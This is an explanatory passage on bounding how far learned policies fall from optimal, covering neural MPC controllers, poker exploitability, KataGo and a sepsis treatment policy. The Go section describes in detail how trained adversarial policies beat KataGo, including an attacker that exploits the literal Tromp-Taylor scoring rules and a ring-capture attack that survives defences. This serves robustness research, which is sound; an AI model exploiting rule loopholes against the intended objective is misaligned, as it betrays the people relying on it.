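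A model predictive control (MPC) solver that plans only a few seconds ahead may choose a poor start to the whole task. Looking further ahead gives better decisions but takes longer to compute, as Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) describe in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*. A bound on how much worse a network is than such a solver therefore doesn't limit how much worse the solver is than the optimal policy.

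### Why engineers replace the solver

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) write in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that the time available for each decision has fallen from hours in chemical plants to milliseconds or microseconds in robotics and power electronics. An alternative to optimizing at each decision is explicit MPC, which computes all the answers in advance and stores them. If the model is linear and the cost quadratic, the possible states divide into regions with flat sides, and a simple linear formula gives the best action in each region. But the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of state variables and limits, so the table of formulas can become too large for a small onboard computer, as the table for ACAS Xu did.

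A network takes up little memory and runs quickly. Engineers can run the solver offline on as many states as they like to train the network and measure its error. But the solver is too slow to measure the error at the machine's current state, where they most need to know it.

### Bounding the gap without knowing the optimum

Duality, a method from optimisation theory, can bound the error in the current state without solving the problem. Suppose a car has to slow by at least 4.5 m/s over the next two seconds. A plan's score is the sum of the squares of the speed lost in each second, and lower scores are better, so gentle braking is favoured. A network outputs a plan to lose 1.9 m/s and then 2.6 m/s.

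1. **Check the plan and add up its cost.** It loses 4.5 m/s, so it is allowed, and it costs 1.9² + 2.6² = 10.37. The optimal plan is the cheapest allowed plan, so it can't cost more than this.
2. **Replace the requirement with a price.** A plan may now lose any amount of speed, but it pays 4 points for each m/s it falls short and gets 4 points back for each m/s extra.
3. **Find the cheapest plan at this price.** It loses 2 m/s in each second and falls short by 0.5 m/s, so it costs 2² + 2² + 4 × 0.5 = 10.0.
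4. **Compare the two problems.** A plan that meets the original requirement pays no penalty under the price and may get a refund, so it costs no more than before. The optimal plan therefore costs at least 10.0 under the original rules.

The optimal cost lies between 10.0 and 10.37, so the network's plan is at most 0.37 from optimal. This problem is small enough to solve by hand. The best plan reduces speed by 2.25 m/s each second and has a cost of 10.125, so the true gap is 0.245.

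The price of 4 is called a dual solution. Any price of zero or more gives a valid lower bound. A price of 3 gives a bound of only 9.0, while a price of 4.5 gives exactly 10.125. A badly chosen price loosens the bound but never makes it false, so even a poorly trained network can safely choose the price.

A real MPC problem has one Lagrange multiplier for each limit. If the objective is quadratic, step 3 has a formula that needs only simple arithmetic. In convex problems (those shaped like a single bowl), the best multipliers close the gap under mild conditions. In other problems, a gap may remain, and step 3 may be as hard as the original problem.

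### Two networks for a car's chassis

Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control using Primal-Dual Neural Networks*, train one network to produce plans and another to produce dual variables. The computer checks that the plan satisfies every constraint and that no dual variable is negative. It then uses the dual variables to compute a lower bound on the optimal objective value and subtracts that bound from the plan's value. The plan can be no further from the optimum than this difference. If the checks pass and the difference is within a chosen tolerance, the computer applies the plan's first action. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, which may be simpler and more cautious.

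Their example is a controller for the forces and torques that steady a car as it turns and rolls. Each plan sets three actions at each of three steps, based on 20 numbers that include the car's speed and the driver's steering. With a tolerance of 1, Zhang and colleagues tested the networks on 100,000 random states and ran the solver on the same states to find the true gaps:

| | True gap | Gap certified by the prices |
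|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00083 | 0.0084 |
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0190 |
| Largest | 1.2552 | 1.2732 |

The median certified gap was ten times the median true gap because the second network's outputs weren't perfect, but the certified gap exceeded the tolerance in only 0.005% of states. The plan network took 0.023 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 1.5 and 2.4 milliseconds for two commercial solvers.

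Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019) moved the method to a car's control unit in a longer paper, *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*. The car should ideally get a decision every 10 milliseconds. The networks took 1.8 milliseconds on average, and a fast solver took 18.7. Explicit MPC didn't apply directly because the car's response changes with its speed, so they built a version with a separate table for each whole number of metres per second. On 10,000 random states, the objective value of this version's plans was 12.8% above the minimum on average and 92% above it at worst. For the network's plans, it was 0.0034% above the minimum on average and 0.3% above it at worst.

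They then tested the networks in a real car, which a robot drove through a lane change while accelerating from 3 to 21.5 m/s. The backup controller never had to take over, and the plans cost 1.1% more than optimal on average. That gap is about 300 times the average on random states, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The optimal cost may have been low during the manoeuvre, which would make a small absolute gap a large percentage. The car may also have passed through states that random sampling rarely produces.

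### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The price check covers each state only as the machine reaches it. To estimate before deployment how often the network will fail, engineers can test it on random states. If the network fails on a random state with probability p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%, so after 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

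Zhang and colleagues use the same formula with much higher confidence. They require each network to pass 3,216 tests, which leaves at most one chance in ten million of accepting a network that fails in more than 0.5% of states. The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the car.

The calculation assumes that the test states are new to the network and that engineers don't keep training networks until one passes. At 95% confidence, a network that fails in 0.1% of states has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If engineers train 20 such networks and test each on fresh states, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the chance of passing by luck is one in ten million, a few dozen attempts make little difference.

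A failure rate of 0.1% can still be too high. At 100 decisions a second, the network would fail every ten seconds on average if the car met the same mix of states as the tests. Failures may also be concentrated in rare situations that random tests miss. If skids make up 0.01% of the states that tests are drawn from, and the network fails in all of them, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests include no skids.

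The bound also applies only to the distribution the test states came from. Zhang and colleagues sampled all 20 numbers uniformly over their whole ranges. If each number stays in the middle half of its range in ordinary driving, only about one in a million uniform samples (1 in 2²⁰) would have all 20 there. The 3,216 tests would then probably include no ordinary driving, so the network could pass every test and still fail constantly on the road.

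The price check doesn't have this weakness, because the computer applies it to the car's actual state. If the network does badly in unfamiliar states, the backup controller takes over more often. The car's performance then depends on the backup, which the bound doesn't cover.

### Testing whole runs

An error that is harmless in one state can push the machine into a worse one, so Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) test whole runs in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They begin with a model predictive controller that tolerates errors up to a fixed size in every action. It leaves room for these errors by planning with slightly tighter limits than the real ones. They prove that it keeps the machine within the real limits and brings it close to its target.

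They then train a network to imitate this controller, and they simulate runs from random starting states. A run passes if the network's action stays within the tolerated error at every step until the machine is close enough to the target for a simple controller to bring it the rest of the way.

Hertneck and colleagues use the example of a simulated chemical reactor, in which the controller sets the coolant flow between 0 and 2. The tolerated error is 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. After training on 1.6 million solved states, the network passed 99.87% of 34,980 runs. They conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of starting states lead to a safe and stable run. Designing, training and testing the controller took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, but the network computes its output in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the solver.

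The 99% comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose when failures are rare. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it would only put the failure rate below 2.5%, not 0.1%. An exact calculation on the reactor's results would put the failure rate below about 0.2% instead of 1%. Even a failed run may have been safe, because exceeding the tolerated error only means that the proof no longer applies.

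This guarantee covers safety and stability but not control cost. The network's simulated runs were almost identical to the original controller's, so their costs were probably close too. But the original controller gives up some performance by planning with tighter limits, and it gives up more when it has to tolerate larger errors.

### The largest possible difference

Random tests can miss a bad state, but an optimisation program can search for the state in which the network and the controller differ most. Schwan and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, which has yes-or-no variables as well as ordinary ones. Each neuron is either active or inactive, as in the ACAS Xu networks, and so is each of the controller's limits. Giving each neuron and limit a yes-or-no variable lets the program describe both the network and the controller exactly.

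If the largest difference is smaller than the error a controller like the reactor's tolerates, the safety proof covers every state rather than only the sampled ones. Schwan and colleagues also give a direct test of stability, which accepts more networks than an earlier method but takes longer to run. Their example is a power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The main obstacle to larger systems is the number of combinations to search, as it was for Reluplex.

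Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, avoid that search. They describe each neuron, and the controller, by inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. From these inequalities they compute a limit on the difference by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. The limit is always valid but may be too high, because the inequalities also allow some behaviour that no real neuron could produce.

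They tested this on a system with two state variables and one action, using networks with 3 to 100 neurons. The limit was close to the largest difference they found by sampling for the small networks, but looser for the larger ones.

Both methods apply to controllers with a fixed linear model and a quadratic cost. The chassis controller's model changes with the car's speed, so neither method covers it directly, even though its networks are small, with 5 or 15 neurons in each layer.

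A small difference in actions also doesn't guarantee a small difference in cost. In the braking example, the network's plan differs from the optimal one by 0.35 m/s in each second, and its cost is 0.245 higher. A plan that loses 2.35 m/s and then 2.25 m/s differs from the optimal one by only 0.1 m/s in one second, but its cost is 0.46 higher. If the plan instead loses 0.1 m/s less than the optimal one in that second, the car doesn't slow down enough.

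### Reusing stored solutions

Castellano and colleagues use stored solutions instead of a network. They solve the problem offline from many starting states, with slightly tightened limits, and store each state along the way with its best action and the cost of the rest of the task. In use, the computer adds to each stored cost a penalty proportional to the distance between the stored state and the current one, then applies the stored action with the lowest total.

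Suppose the penalty is 5 points per unit of distance. One stored state has a cost of 10 and is 0.2 away, for a total of 11. Another has a cost of 9 but is 0.5 away, for a total of 11.5. The computer applies the first state's action because its total is lower. If the penalty is steep enough and the stored states are dense enough, the policy is guaranteed to cost at most 11 from the current state. Subtracting the penalties gives lower limits of 9 and 6.5 on the optimal cost of the tightened problem. The higher limit is 9, so the policy's cost is at most 2 above that optimum. This bound covers the cost of the whole task, while the bound for the chassis controller covers only a short plan.

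To keep the gap below 10% everywhere, each possible state needs a stored state nearby. With a stored cost of 10 and the same penalty, the two states must be within about 0.095 of each other. Castellano and colleagues used up to 11 starting values for each state variable in their tests. Using 11 values for each gives 121 combinations for two variables, but about 7 × 10²⁰ for the 20 numbers in the chassis problem.

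In tests on an inverted pendulum and an unstable linear system, the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than standard MPC, with a modest loss of performance. With enough stored solutions, it outperformed MPC controllers with short prediction horizons. Engineers can add new solutions at any time without retraining.

The guarantee holds only if the discount factor times L is below 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. In an unstable system, L is greater than 1. If L is 1.1, the discount factor has to be below 0.91, which limits the effective horizon to about 11 steps. The method may still work well with a higher discount factor, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof also assumes that the computer finds the lowest total among all stored states, but the tests searched only the nearest 100 to save time.

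### When the model is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the model of the machine, though in different ways. Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded braking. The plan to slow the car by 4.5 m/s then slows it by only 3.6 m/s, which leaves it going too fast. The computer still certifies the plan as within 0.37 of optimal, because that bound is correct for the modeled car, which is assumed to brake fully.

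For the chassis controller, Zhang and colleagues assume that the car's parameters are known or can be predicted perfectly, and that the driver's steering can be predicted. The 1.1% figure from the lane change doesn't test these assumptions, because it compares the network's plans with the best plans under the same model.

Hertneck and colleagues also simulate their test runs on the model that the controller uses. The tolerated error could cover faults that act like a wrong action, such as weak brakes, but Hertneck and colleagues use all of it for the network's mistakes. An engineer could reserve part of it for faults in the machine, but would then need a more accurate network. The stored costs of Castellano and colleagues also come from a model, and in practice the value of L may too.

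A bound on the difference between a network's actions and the original controller's depends less on the machine than other bounds do. It holds even if the model of the machine is completely wrong, because it only compares two formulas. But it is useful only if the original controller works well on the real machine, and proving that the machine is stable still requires the model.

Replanning corrects some of the error. After one second with weak brakes, the car has lost 1.52 m/s instead of 1.9, so the next plan brakes harder. Engineers can also compare the state the model predicted with the state the sensors measure a moment later. This check doesn't require the optimal policy, and it can reveal an error that comparing the network with the solver would not.

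## Poker and Go: measuring a policy by its worst opponent

A poker or Go program can win for years and still lose badly to an unfamiliar opponent, so match results can't show how close its policy is to perfect play. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers also ask how much a policy would lose to the opponent that best exploits it. They have computed this loss exactly for one form of poker. In Go, they can only train opponents against the policy and count how often those opponents win.

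### Best response and exploitability

A best response to a policy is an opponent's policy that has the highest average score against it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, an opponent who always plays paper gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per game on average. Always playing rock gains nothing and always playing scissors loses 0.1, so always playing paper is the best response.

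In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose all three options equally often. An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees at least the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A policy's exploitability is how far it falls below this value against a best response. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, so the player who favours rock has an exploitability of 0.1.

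As in chess, perfect play doesn't win as much as possible against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always chooses rock, while a player who always chose paper would win every game.

Calculating exploitability doesn't require a perfect policy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that fixing one player's policy leaves the opponent with an ordinary decision problem, whose optimal policy is the best response.

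Exploitability can also be measured without knowing the value of the game. Suppose perfect play earns the first player v points per game, and a policy earns at least a points in the first seat and loses at most b points in the second against any opponent. The policy falls short of perfect play by v − a in the first seat and b − v in the second. These shortfalls add up to b − a, so v cancels out. If the players alternate seats, the policy's exploitability per game is half of this sum. Finding a and b takes two best-response calculations, one for each seat.

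Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, note that the sum is a duality gap, the difference between an upper and a lower limit, like the limits on the braking plan's cost in the previous section. They call the whole sum "exploitability", while Timbers and colleagues use the term for half of it, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had "essentially" solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards, which appear between four rounds of betting. "Heads-up" means that two people play, and "limit" means that the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises.

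The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. It is smaller than checkers but harder to solve, because a player can't see the opponent's cards and must use the same policy whatever hand the opponent holds. A good policy also has to randomise. If a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent can fold whenever the player bets.

The solution uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two copies of a program play each other repeatedly. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by following the best single policy in hindsight. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision point, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player first chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper. The player loses 1 point, but would have drawn with paper and won with scissors. The regrets are 1 for paper and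 2 for scissors, so the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

As both players' average regrets over many games fall towards zero, so does the exploitability of their average policies. Adding the two average regrets cancels out what each player actually won, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. This leaves the total that best responses would win against the two average policies, which is the sum of those policies' shortfalls from perfect play.

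Bowling and colleagues used a faster version, CFR+, which never lets a total fall below zero. If an action has built up a regret of −50 and then starts to do better than the alternatives by 1 point per round, ordinary CFR waits more than 50 rounds before trying it, while CFR+ tries it in the next round. The computation ran on 200 computers for 68.5 days and went through the whole game 1,579 times. Compression reduced the space needed for the totals and the policy from 262 TB to less than 11 TB.

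CFR+ gave a better result when Bowling and colleagues used the final policies instead of the averages. The argument about average regret doesn't cover the final policies, so the researchers had to measure exploitability directly. Computing an exact best response means working backwards through the game and weighting each hand the policy might hold by how likely the policy would have been to bet as it did with that hand. Researchers long thought this was too slow for hold'em. In 2011, Michael Johanson and colleagues made it feasible, partly by evaluating all of the responder's possible hands together, which works because a policy's bets can't depend on cards it can't see. Bowling and colleagues checked the program on small games and against separate calculations for simple policies.

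The final policy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each game. As the dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per game on average against any opponent, and as the non-dealer it loses at most 89.7. The game's value to the dealer therefore lies between these two numbers, and the exploitability is half the difference between them, apart from rounding.

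Bowling and colleagues considered this close enough because nobody could detect the remaining flaw by playing. They imagine a person who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best response. Over those roughly 61 million games, the person would win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus on average. But the standard deviation due to luck would be about 39,000 big blinds, so Cepheus would still have about a 6% chance of finishing ahead. This standard depends on how much luck the game involves, because a flaw of the same size would be easier to detect in a game where results varied less.

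### Why match results mislead

Bowling and colleagues also measured earlier poker programs against a best response and in matches against Cepheus. The table gives the programs' losses in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
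| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but a best response would have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus wins. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Its designers solved the game in separate pieces, which allowed finer distinctions between hands but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

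Matches also need a huge number of games to measure small differences. After 100,000 ordinary games, the margin of error is about 31 thousandths of a big blind, larger than any of the losses to Cepheus in the table. A developer who only played these programs against one another could easily have concluded that they were all close to perfect.

### No-limit poker and local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, so the heads-up version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. The leading programs in 2016 solved a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then matched each real situation to the closest one in the smaller game.

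Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker doesn't see the program's cards, but it can ask how likely the program would be to take each action with any given hand. It plays as follows:

1. At the start, treat every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
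2. After each of the program's actions, make hands more likely if the program often takes that action with them, and less likely if it rarely does.
3. For each possible bet, calculate the average winnings, assuming that the program either folds at once or stays in and nobody bets again.
4. Choose the action with the highest average, or fold if every other option loses money.

For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips and the attacker has an even chance of winning it. If nobody bets, the attacker wins 5 chips on average. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds 40% of the time, and when it calls, the attacker wins 45% of the time. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips, more than the 5 from not betting, so the attacker bets.

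The attacker plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling ran the attacker with 56 betting options, first in all four rounds and then only in the last two, with the attacker checking or calling in the first two. The table gives its average winnings in whole big blinds per hand.

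| Program | Attacker can bet in all rounds | Attacker can bet only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.43 | 3.30 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, and all four programs could lose more than four times that much. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the main computer poker competition in 2016, where the winner of each match among the top three won by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1, although the attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

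The two columns also show how much a lower limit on exploitability depends on the attacker. With fewer options, the attacker won eight times as much from Hyperborean 2013, because the attacker otherwise tends to bet too early, before it has learned much about the other hand. From the first column alone, three of the four programs would seem about as exploitable as one that folds every hand.

Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. The attacker won 2.6 to 4.0 big blinds per hand from each of the four programs using only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its remaining chips, and the programs' smaller games almost always included both. The programs had nearly converged within those games, so the losses are mainly approximation error.

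A fifth program distinguished every hand but modeled only those two bet sizes. When the attacker was also limited to them, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, while an exact best response under the same limit would have won 0.09. When Lisý and Bowling allowed the attacker other bet sizes, it won 2.40. An attack can therefore fail even though the program has a small flaw that an exact calculation would find, or a much larger one that the attacker's allowed bets can't exploit.

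### Training an opponent

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced these with learning, so their method works for many two-player games. Their attacker combines a neural network with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, but the search predicts the target's replies using the target's own policy.

The first tests of the method used small games where the best response can be calculated exactly. In liar's dice and Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, the neural-network attacker won 86–97% of what a best response would have won. On Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, compared with 30 millionths of a second for the exact calculation, so the method is only useful for games that are too large to solve.

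In a larger hold'em game with few bet sizes, the learned attacker and local best response fell short against different opponents. Against a player who always calls, local best response won 99% of the maximum possible amount, because its assumption that nobody bets again was correct, while the learned attacker won 69%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker won 99% and local best response won 65%.

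A failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is close to optimal. Timbers and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-type program to play chess and attacked versions of it from different points in training. The attacker beat the version after 50,000 updates but none of the versions after 100,000 or more. Even the finished program, with search, couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5, so those later versions were still far from perfect. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against them.

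Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones in games like chess. A program that always plays the same move in a given position, and loses to one sequence of moves, is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to beat a program.

### Opponents that beat KataGo

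KataGo is far stronger than any human at Go, although it makes mistakes in the difficult endgames described in the section on chess and Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers specifically to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo without search and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

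The strongest attacker won all 1,000 games against the latest KataGo network without search. It won 97.3% of another 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of a program that resigns every game, so KataGo is barely better than that program by this measure. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by reaching one kind of position that KataGo plays badly.

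In this attack, KataGo builds a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Human players can usually see the danger and save the group.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still wins most games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. The larger search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

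### The objection about the rules

Wang and colleagues' first successful attack worked differently, and Go players could reasonably object to it. In games between people, the players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many computer programs use and which count every stone left on the board. The first attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and KataGo got no points for the territory containing those stones. Under human scoring, KataGo would have won.

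The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo had. Timbers and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own Go program and also say that human players would have scored the games as wins for the program.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and that they had set it to use them. Passing was therefore a mistake under the stated objective, though it would have been harmless in the game people intend to play. Their more convincing reply is an experiment in which they blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 games. Training a new attacker against this patched version produced the ring attack, which doesn't depend on passing and also works against the unpatched KataGo.

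### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an amateur-level player should win almost no games against either. The attacker was also at a disadvantage, because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

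People transfer the attack to other Go programs better than the trained attacker does. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without computer help. He won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt in the same way, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one detail of KataGo's network.

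A KataGo developer suggests an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack. Fights over ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. They also have a vast number of variations, depending for instance on the ring's size and whether the stones inside it can survive. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't reliably carry over to these. If so, this is the same problem as in the chess endgames, where mistakes were more common in rare kinds of position, except that here an opponent can create the rare position on purpose.

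### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to train it against the attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with ring-shaped groups. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 positions of search.

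Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they repeated two steps for nine rounds: they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They tried this because ring-shaped groups are large, and a network that works patch by patch might fail to recognise them.

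| Defended program | Attacker | Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
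| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024).)

All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule, but its developer found that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies, probably because the rule almost never matters in ordinary games.

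The vision transformer's failure makes it less likely that convolution causes the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They mainly suspect training by self-play. Playing only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both copies misjudge in the same way.

The arms race shows again how a weak attacker can make a policy look safe. After the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attacker did poorly against the network it had trained to beat, so those networks looked more robust than the others. But the last attacker beat all of them, even when they searched deeply, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. The final network could also have looked nearly safe, because the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the network searched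 4,096 positions. The last attacker of the arms race still won 42% when the network searched 16 times as many.

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, particularly against deep search. Training the last attacker of the arms race took 26% as much computing as training the network it beat, and training the separate attacker took less than 5%. Defending against any one fixed attack took much less computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could practise against. Tseng and colleagues think a defence might work if researchers could find a wide enough range of attacks with little computing.

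They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with training methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. CFR worked for limit hold'em, but it is hard to apply to games as large as Go. Another method, DeepNash, approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go. Nobody knows yet whether a Go program trained this way would resist the ring attack.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% as evidence that strong game-playing policies are vulnerable. It also describes MADRID, a faster tool that can search for situations in which a policy does badly without the need to train a new opponent. A wider search of this kind could find weaknesses that a single trained attacker misses, but it would give only a lower bound on exploitability. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from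 May 2024, so their results don't show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness.

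## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy from records alone

Doctors can't test an unproven treatment policy on patients the way researchers can test a Go program by having it play thousands of games against an attacker. Researchers who train a treatment policy on hospital records usually have to judge it from records too, and these contain the results of doctors' decisions, not the policy's. The best-known case is the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis.

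In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. As *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains, experts still disagree about the right balance between the two.

### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, started from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of data on each patient, including vital signs and laboratory results, and divided it into four-hour steps. They then built a Markov decision process:

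- **States:** a clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour records into 750 groups of similar patients. Death and discharge are two further states.
- **Actions:** five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 combinations.
- **Transition probabilities:** these come from counting how often each state followed each state and action. The policy may choose only doses that doctors used fairly often, and the model leaves out transitions seen fewer than five times.
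- **Reward:** a patient who survives earns 100 points at the end and a patient who dies earns −100, with γ = 0.99.

The researchers solved the model by policy iteration, which computes the values of the current policy, switches every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. They built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions from a separate database.

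On those admissions, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' treatments.

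A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8% without discounting, or less than 2% with the discount for a typical stay of 14 steps. The actual hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the policy would have to prevent at least half of the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues write that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for the previous 10 to 15 years, so an estimate this large is a reason to look closely at how they obtained it.

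### An exact solution to an estimated model

A computer can exactly solve a model with 750 states and 25 actions, so optimisation error is negligible. If the policy is not optimal for real patients, the cause must be the estimated transition probabilities, the coarse states or the reward.

The training data contain roughly 197,000 transitions, an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. If 5% of patients in one combination die in the next four hours, a sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no deaths.

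Solving the model exactly can make such errors worse, because the solver chooses the dose with the best estimated outcome. Suppose five rarely used doses each have a true mortality of 20%, and the records contain five patients for each dose. There is an 86% chance that at least one of these doses has no recorded deaths. The solver will then choose that dose over a common one whose mortality is correctly estimated at 20%. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes this criticism of sepsis policies, noting that in severely ill patients common treatments have reliably poor results, while rare ones may have high but noisy estimated values.

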